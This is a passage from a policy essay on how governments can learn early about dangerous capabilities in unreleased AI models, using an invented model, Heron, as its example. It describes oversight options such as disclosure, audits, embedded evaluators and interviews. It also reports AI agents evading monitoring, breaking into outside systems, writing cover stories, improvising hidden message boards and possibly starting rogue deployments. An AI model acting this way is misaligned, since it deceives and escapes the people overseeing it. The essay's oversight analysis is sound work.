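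The companies' lobbying doesn't fit the theory well either, because a company that hoped to shut out rivals with heavy regulation would have less reason to fight it. The New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). But his accusation also gives officials a good reason to judge a company by the rules it opposes as well as by its warnings.

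Alexander makes a strong case that the fear is sincere, but his survey weakens the case for treating it as an early warning. If academics who have never seen an unreleased model are as worried as the people who work on one, the worry probably doesn't come from anything secret. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) supports the opposite view, since lab staff work with models the public hasn't seen, and their warnings sound exaggerated to people who know only the released ones. Both may be partly right, and an official can find out in a given case by asking what the employee has seen that outsiders have not.

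The marketing objection belongs in the calculation's false alarm rate. An executive who is about to sell shares might warn about powerful AI whether or not the lab had anything new, so the warning barely changes the estimate. An employee who resigns and gives up shares has less reason to invent a danger. The objection hardly applies to a confidential report to an official, which advertises nothing, or to complaints inside a company. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' internal warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule.

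### Four questions for the person who calls

Officials may be tempted to judge a report by the employee's motives. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which drew a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers, found that at least 87 percent had acted for apparently moral reasons. But a sincere person can still be mistaken, as Lemoine probably was. Four questions about the facts are more useful:

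- **Which model?** The official needs the internal name and the version, because a lab may have dozens of snapshots and the next one may behave differently.
- **Which test?** "It's terrifyingly good at hacking" could mean anything. The name of the test, the score and the number of attempts allow a specialist to judge the result or repeat it.
- **Which date?** A date lets the official find the right records, and compare the result with what the lab had reported by then.
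- **Who else saw it?** Other witnesses can confirm the result, and the answer also reveals whether the caller saw it personally or heard about it from one of them.

The tester could answer all four questions: the February 26 version of Heron, the lab's network intrusion test, March 1, and eleven colleagues. Few employees would dare to give so much detail, but a mistaken report would be even less likely to include it. If such a report had a 5 percent chance of arriving when the capability was real and a 0.2 percent chance when it was not, it would raise the official's estimate that the capability was real from 5 percent to 57 percent.

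It also helps to know whether she told the company first and how it replied. Whistleblowers in the 30 cases tended to turn to more independent, outside recipients over time, so an official may well be the second or third person to hear. The lab may already have an innocent explanation, which a specialist can check too.

*Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) describes how an auditor can expose an employee who reported in confidence by investigating the company soon afterwards. An official who asked the lab for the March 1 Heron transcripts on March 3 would give it a list of 12 suspects. Asking for every network intrusion result from the first quarter, for all internal models, would produce the same transcripts without pointing to anyone in particular. But the official would have to wait until the quarter had ended, or widen the request in some other way.

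When an official has no way to check a report, the file should say that nobody investigated it rather than call it "unsubstantiated", which a successor could easily mistake for a finding that it was wrong. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a mathematical model of reporting in Britain's health service, gives a known decision not to pursue a report a likelihood ratio of one. This means the decision is no evidence about whether the report was true. If a second employee calls about Heron in May, the official will need to know that the March report is still open.

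### What officials did after the alarms

Coxon's resignation led to the invitation to testify in New York and may also have influenced Congress. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited the resignation with uniting Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block catastrophically dangerous models. No other outlet is known to have confirmed that the resignation was the cause.

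The federal response was mixed. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause", because China would not. Lau and colleagues noted that Republican senators blocked the fast-tracking of two AI safety bills that month. President Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax", then signed the voluntary accord with AI companies on September 29. The public alarm may have contributed to the accord, but so may that month's new disclosures of AI agents breaking into outside systems.

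Officials asked harder questions when they had a specific event to ask about. On September 9, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI 16 detailed questions about the Hugging Face breach and demanded documents by October 1 (Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026)). He cited "new, disturbing evidence" about the breach. In August, Representative Greg Casar had led dozens of members of Congress in asking both OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies answered in part, and neither was as open as the members had asked, according to Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

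Four senators responded to the Axios story in November within about a day, and *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) collected their statements. Mark Kelly called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies. Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to leave the matter until next year, Chris Van Hollen said Congress must step up, and Bernie Sanders wanted an immediate pause in advanced AI development. None of the four is known to have asked either company which model had written the cover stories, or to have asked to see a transcript.

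## What a government needs besides volunteers

A single senator can ask a lab for a transcript but cannot force the lab to hand it over. A government that doesn't want to depend on leaks needs ways to learn about a model even if every employee keeps quiet.

### Required disclosure about internal models

California lets labs decide most of what goes into their quarterly summaries of internal risk, and New York will do the same from January. In their April 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues listed four categories of information that labs should disclose about internal models. The table applies their list to the invented model Heron.

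| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose | What an honest report on Heron would show |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; large differences from the lab's public models | A jump in hacking ability |
| Usage | The model's tasks; how long it works without human steering | Heron writes code and runs experiments |
| Safety mitigations | Safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Whether anyone had tried to fool the monitoring that Heron evaded in July |
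| Governance | Forbidden uses; behaviours the lab watches for; who has access | Roughly how many people could confirm the March result |

To limit the burden, they suggested starting with four items: the behaviours a lab monitors and how it plans to respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews. The second item would have exposed Heron's hacking. The short list leaves out scores on AI research tests, so it would give less warning of faster AI research, the danger that existing laws cover least.

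Labs would report whenever their use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Suppose Heron's lab reported on February 1, when internal use began. Officials could hear about the hacking within days if the lab treated the discovery as a significant change. But the lab could argue that finding a new ability doesn't change how it uses the model, in which case its next report wouldn't be due until May 2, 62 days after the discovery. Charnock and colleagues mention a better rule, which would require a lab to report anything that invalidates its published argument that the model is safe to use.

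Stix and colleagues recommended that labs write a system card before internal use begins and share it with relevant government agencies, so that officials hear earlier. For Heron, that would mean January 31 at the latest, a month before anyone knew about the hacking. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour also appeared only after Anthropic's staff had started using it. An early card would tell officials that a model exists, which they often cannot learn otherwise, but they would still need later reports.

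They also recommended that labs test for models that secretly pursue unintended goals, limit who may use a model, set up internal oversight bodies, and plan for emergencies with governments. They suggested that a government could offer labs access to energy and better security in return for openness.

For faster AI research, the most useful proposal comes from Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. They described 14 measures and picked out four as promising for confidential reports to governments: how far AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert the lab's research, how the lab divides its computing power between activities, and the capital share, defined as

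capital share = spending on computing ÷ total spending on AI research and development

A lab that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else has a capital share of 75 percent. A rise to 90 percent could mean that AI systems were doing work people used to do, or only that the lab was training a bigger model, so Chan and colleagues advised reading several measures together.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises these measures for lagging behind events and for having no threshold at which anyone must act. An official who learned that the capital share had reached 90 percent would have no rule for what to do. Labs can also count only the incidents they notice. On July 15, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that it knew of no attack by its agents on another company.

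No law yet requires any of these lists, although Anthropic voluntarily publishes some similar figures. Charnock and colleagues conceded that outsiders would struggle to verify such reports, but thought labs had little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. That may deter lies, but it helps with early warning only if someone can discover a lie in time.

### Outside auditors

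Auditors could check what a lab has written. Six companies promised four layers of control under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

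According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The findings go to the board, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to share them with the government. Officials might therefore not hear of a serious problem even if an auditor found it in time.

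Illinois is the first state to make audits compulsory. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), its SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to check whether they comply with the law's rules. An annual compliance audit is a poor source of early warning, because a lab can follow its own safety framework perfectly while its model learns to break into networks. Annual audits are also too infrequent. Heron's lab used the model for 194 days after the March discovery, so an audit on a random day of the year would have only a 53 percent chance of falling in that period.

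Writing up findings also takes time. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on October 20 and November 5, roughly two to three months after the report's date.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the most ambitious outside review so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their strongest in-house models, read the models' unedited reasoning, and see private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it very hard to shut down. None of the government summaries that existing law requires would clearly have contained that finding.

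METR acknowledged that any company could have left the pilot without the public knowing, and that companies could redact private information about themselves. It also said it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the labs. A government with a legal right to the same material would not need to be so tactful.

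### Evaluators and officials inside the lab

It is difficult to judge from outside whether a whole AI system is dangerous. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at the security company XBOW and has tested unreleased models, said that this may require access to the system's tools, permissions, safeguards and logs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report. Evaluators stationed in a lab could have that access.

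*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the short history of embedded assessments. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

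Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR evaluators have since moved into Anthropic, which cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators similar access.

Evaluators stationed at a lab could learn of a new capability almost as soon as the lab does. In *Send Them In*, Leicht imagines them reading the company's internal chat, sitting in the cafeteria and looking through logs, because the moment to intervene may come long before release. Such an evaluator might have heard about Heron's hacking on March 2.

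A government might still not hear on March 2. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish at least quarterly and take serious concerns first to a senior employee, then to the board, and to a government body only if those steps fail. This order gives the lab a fair chance to fix a problem, but it could use up most of the warning time. A government that wants early warning needs a rule requiring evaluators to tell it about certain findings immediately, whatever the lab is doing about them.

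A lab could also let evaluators work in its offices but keep them away from its most secret project. "Employee-like access" means little at a lab with strict need-to-know restrictions, where most employees can't see that project either. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore ask for the same access as senior alignment researchers or the staff who do similar risk assessments, and for a reason whenever the lab refuses a request. Officials would also learn from a refusal where to look.

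Critics of the current arrangements compare them with bank supervision, which Amodei had cited as a precedent. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that bank supervisors are effective because the bank cannot cut off their pay and because they can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and ultimately freeze a product. Anthropic's evaluators have none of these advantages. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert quoted by 凤凰网, said that if a lab chooses its evaluators, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks like an internal compliance department.

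For early warning, the power to halt a model matters less than the other two, because an evaluator who can only observe and report could still have told a government about Heron. Who pays the evaluator matters more. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture and has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

Officials could monitor unreleased models themselves. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* uses the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as a familiar example, but argues that working on site matters less than having broad access to information and long experience with one company. No government is known to have stationed officials at a frontier lab.

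### Confidential interviews with staff

An official can question the tester instead of waiting for a call. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* notes that bank supervisors can read internal documents and interview employees at all levels. If officials interviewed the lab's evaluators every month, the Heron discovery would reach them after about two weeks on average.

Asking employees questions makes it easier for them to speak, because an employee who answers a routine question has not gone behind anyone's back. It also makes it harder to stay silent, because in the United States knowingly lying to federal officials about a matter within their jurisdiction is a crime, whereas most employees who never call anyone break no law. Suppose that each of the 12 people who know about Heron's result has a 5 percent chance of volunteering it. The chance that at least one does is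 46 percent. If officials interview only four of them and each has a 50 percent chance of answering honestly, the chance that at least one does is 94 percent. These numbers are invented, and the four would probably influence one another, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were well off.

Interviews also give a source some protection. If officials ask every evaluator the same questions each month, the lab cannot tell who mentioned Heron, provided the officials do not act on the answer too obviously. They should choose people by job rather than at random. A random sample of 40 from a technical staff of 1,000 would have only a 39 percent chance of including any of the 12.

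The lab could coach its staff, insist that a company lawyer attend, or leave people off the list of employees it gives officials. Officials would need their own access to the staff directory and the right to interview employees alone. They should also ask about specific tests. METR's criticisms of the wording of Anthropic's staff survey apply equally to a badly designed government interview.

No government is known to interview lab staff routinely. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators will be able to speak directly to employees. This will work only if employees believe it is safe to talk, and the October firings at OpenAI gave them reason to wonder whether it is.

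### A legal duty on named staff

SB 53 and RAISE put their reporting duties on companies. A law could instead put the duty on an individual. The U.S. nuclear regulation 10 CFR Part 21 requires a director or responsible officer to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within two days of learning of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. An individual who knowingly fails to do so can face a civil penalty.

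For AI, the nearest proposal comes from Charnock, Williams and colleagues, who would make a senior safety employee accountable for responding to evaluators' findings. That employee would answer to the company, but early warning would require a duty to report to the government. The head of evaluations, for example, could be required to tell officials within three days whenever a model passes a preset limit, such as breaking into half of a standard set of test networks. Under that rule, officials would have heard about Heron by March 4.

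Requiring two or three people at each lab to report avoids much of the trouble with Joseph Rotblat's proposal that all citizens should have to inform. Colleagues would know exactly who had to report and what, and those people could report without seeming disloyal. Silence would also become more informative. Suppose the duty raised the chance of hearing about a real capability from 11 percent, as in the earlier example, to 60 percent. An official who heard nothing would then lower their estimate that the capability exists from 5 percent to 2.3 percent, instead of to 4.5 percent, even if nervousness among those required to report raised the false alarm rate from 2 percent to 10 percent.

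The lab could get around the duty by postponing the test, testing with weak elicitation, or keeping the named person out of the project. The duty should therefore fall on whoever runs the tests, and the law would have to specify which tests a lab must run and when. The law would still not cover any danger that nobody had thought to set a limit for.

### Monitoring large computing clusters

Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that they are hard to hide. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told companies to report the location and total power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would take about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40 percent, to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 53 applies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department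 had finished a permanent reporting rule.

Monitoring would give the earliest signal, because officials would see a large training run before the model existed. It would also include companies with little revenue, which California's summaries do not cover. But it would not reveal what a model can do. Officials could have known in December that Heron's lab was training a large model and still have heard nothing about hacking in March.

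The government would learn more from knowing how the lab uses its chips. Chan and colleagues expected that automating AI research could shift computing power towards running models internally. A sudden shift like this in February would suggest that Heron had started doing a lot of the lab's work. They also noted that nobody has yet developed a reliable way to classify computing use. Until someone does, a lab could describe internal research as customer traffic, or spread its work over several sites and rented machines.

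### What staff add to official powers

Even with all these powers, officials would mostly see what the lab records and what they think to request, while an employee can report that something strange is going on without being asked. None of the disclosure lists would have covered the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised, because nobody expected them.

Employees can also reveal that a declaration is false. If the lab left the March result out of its report, an auditor who checked the report against the files the lab supplied might find no discrepancy, but the person who drafted the report would know that the result was missing.

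Employees can also tell auditors where to look. Under the assumptions used earlier, a week of testing that catches 80 percent of real cases has a 4 percent chance of finding a dangerous capability at a lab picked at random, and about an 18 percent chance at a lab that an employee has reported. Staff can help in this way without being whistleblowers. For example, an Anthropic employee initiated the METR exercise that found holes in the company's monitoring.

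A report is much more useful to an official who can check it. Without the right to examine Heron, the official's estimate would stay at 23 percent after the tester's call. With access and competent testers, the official could find out within about a week. Labs must also be required to keep old versions of their models, since a lab could otherwise replace Heron before the testers arrived. Employees may also be more willing to take a risk if they know somebody will act on their report.

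### Cost, secrets and scarce experts

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up embedded evaluation. Spending $200 million a year would take 40 percent of the revenue of a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold. Hill warned that continuous supervision of banks favours large firms, which can absorb the cost. Disclosure is much cheaper. Charnock and colleagues expected most of its cost to come from setup, including inventorying internal models, after which labs could reuse existing evaluation results. The burden on smaller labs is therefore a good reason to scale embedded evaluation to the size of the lab, but a weak argument against disclosure.

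Labs also worry about trade secrets. Figures on computing use could reveal a new training run to competitors, and evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their work. Charnock, Williams and colleagues answer that labs can vet evaluators, limit what they take off site and bar them from joining a rival for a time. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect some figures as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect each lab's secrets but would be almost useless for early warning, because an official could not tell which lab had the problem. Confidential reports from each lab are the better compromise.

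The more people know about a model, the more people could leak it or let a spy in. The usual reply is that evaluators working on site, on the lab's own machines, are safer than files sent elsewhere. This is convincing when thousands of people at the lab use the model, but if only 12 know about a project, six evaluators would increase the number by half. The government's files could also become a target, so officials should read the most sensitive documents at the lab instead of keeping copies.

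The hardest objection to answer is that governments lack the expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examined one developer's proposed rules and found that policymakers would still have to build much of what the rules depend on, including thresholds, ways to measure risk, and institutions to carry out the assessments. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop one possible answer, a regulator modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An industry body could probably hire experts more easily than a ministry, but it might be reluctant to embarrass its members.

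Governments can also use outside evaluators such as METR, though few organisations can do this work and METR already reviews several labs. Bank supervisors have missed major failures and have often been criticised for growing too close to the banks, as Hill acknowledged. A government that relies on outside evaluators therefore needs some specialists of its own who can repeat an important test and notice when an evaluator has been too easily satisfied.

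The table compares the options for a capability that a lab's testers have just discovered. It assumes monthly interviews and a three-day limit for the legal duty. No government has adopted either for AI.

| Means | Delay before a government hears | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Days if the lab calls the change significant; otherwise up to 90 days | Every internal model at the labs the law covers | The lab writes the report |
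| Outside audit | Months, or more than a year | The controls and records the auditor examines | Too slow, and the findings may go only to the board |
| Stationed evaluators | Days with a direct line to officials; otherwise months | Whatever the lab lets them see | The lab chooses and often pays them |
| Confidential interviews | About two weeks on average | What the interviewed staff know | Staff may be coached or afraid |
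| Legal duty on named staff | Three days | Results that pass a limit set in advance | The lab can delay or weaken the test |
| Computing monitoring | None for a large training run, which shows up before the model exists | Large clusters, including those of labs with no product | Does not show what the model can do |
| Insider report | Hours, or never | Anything an employee notices, including what no form asks about | Depends on one person's courage and judgement |
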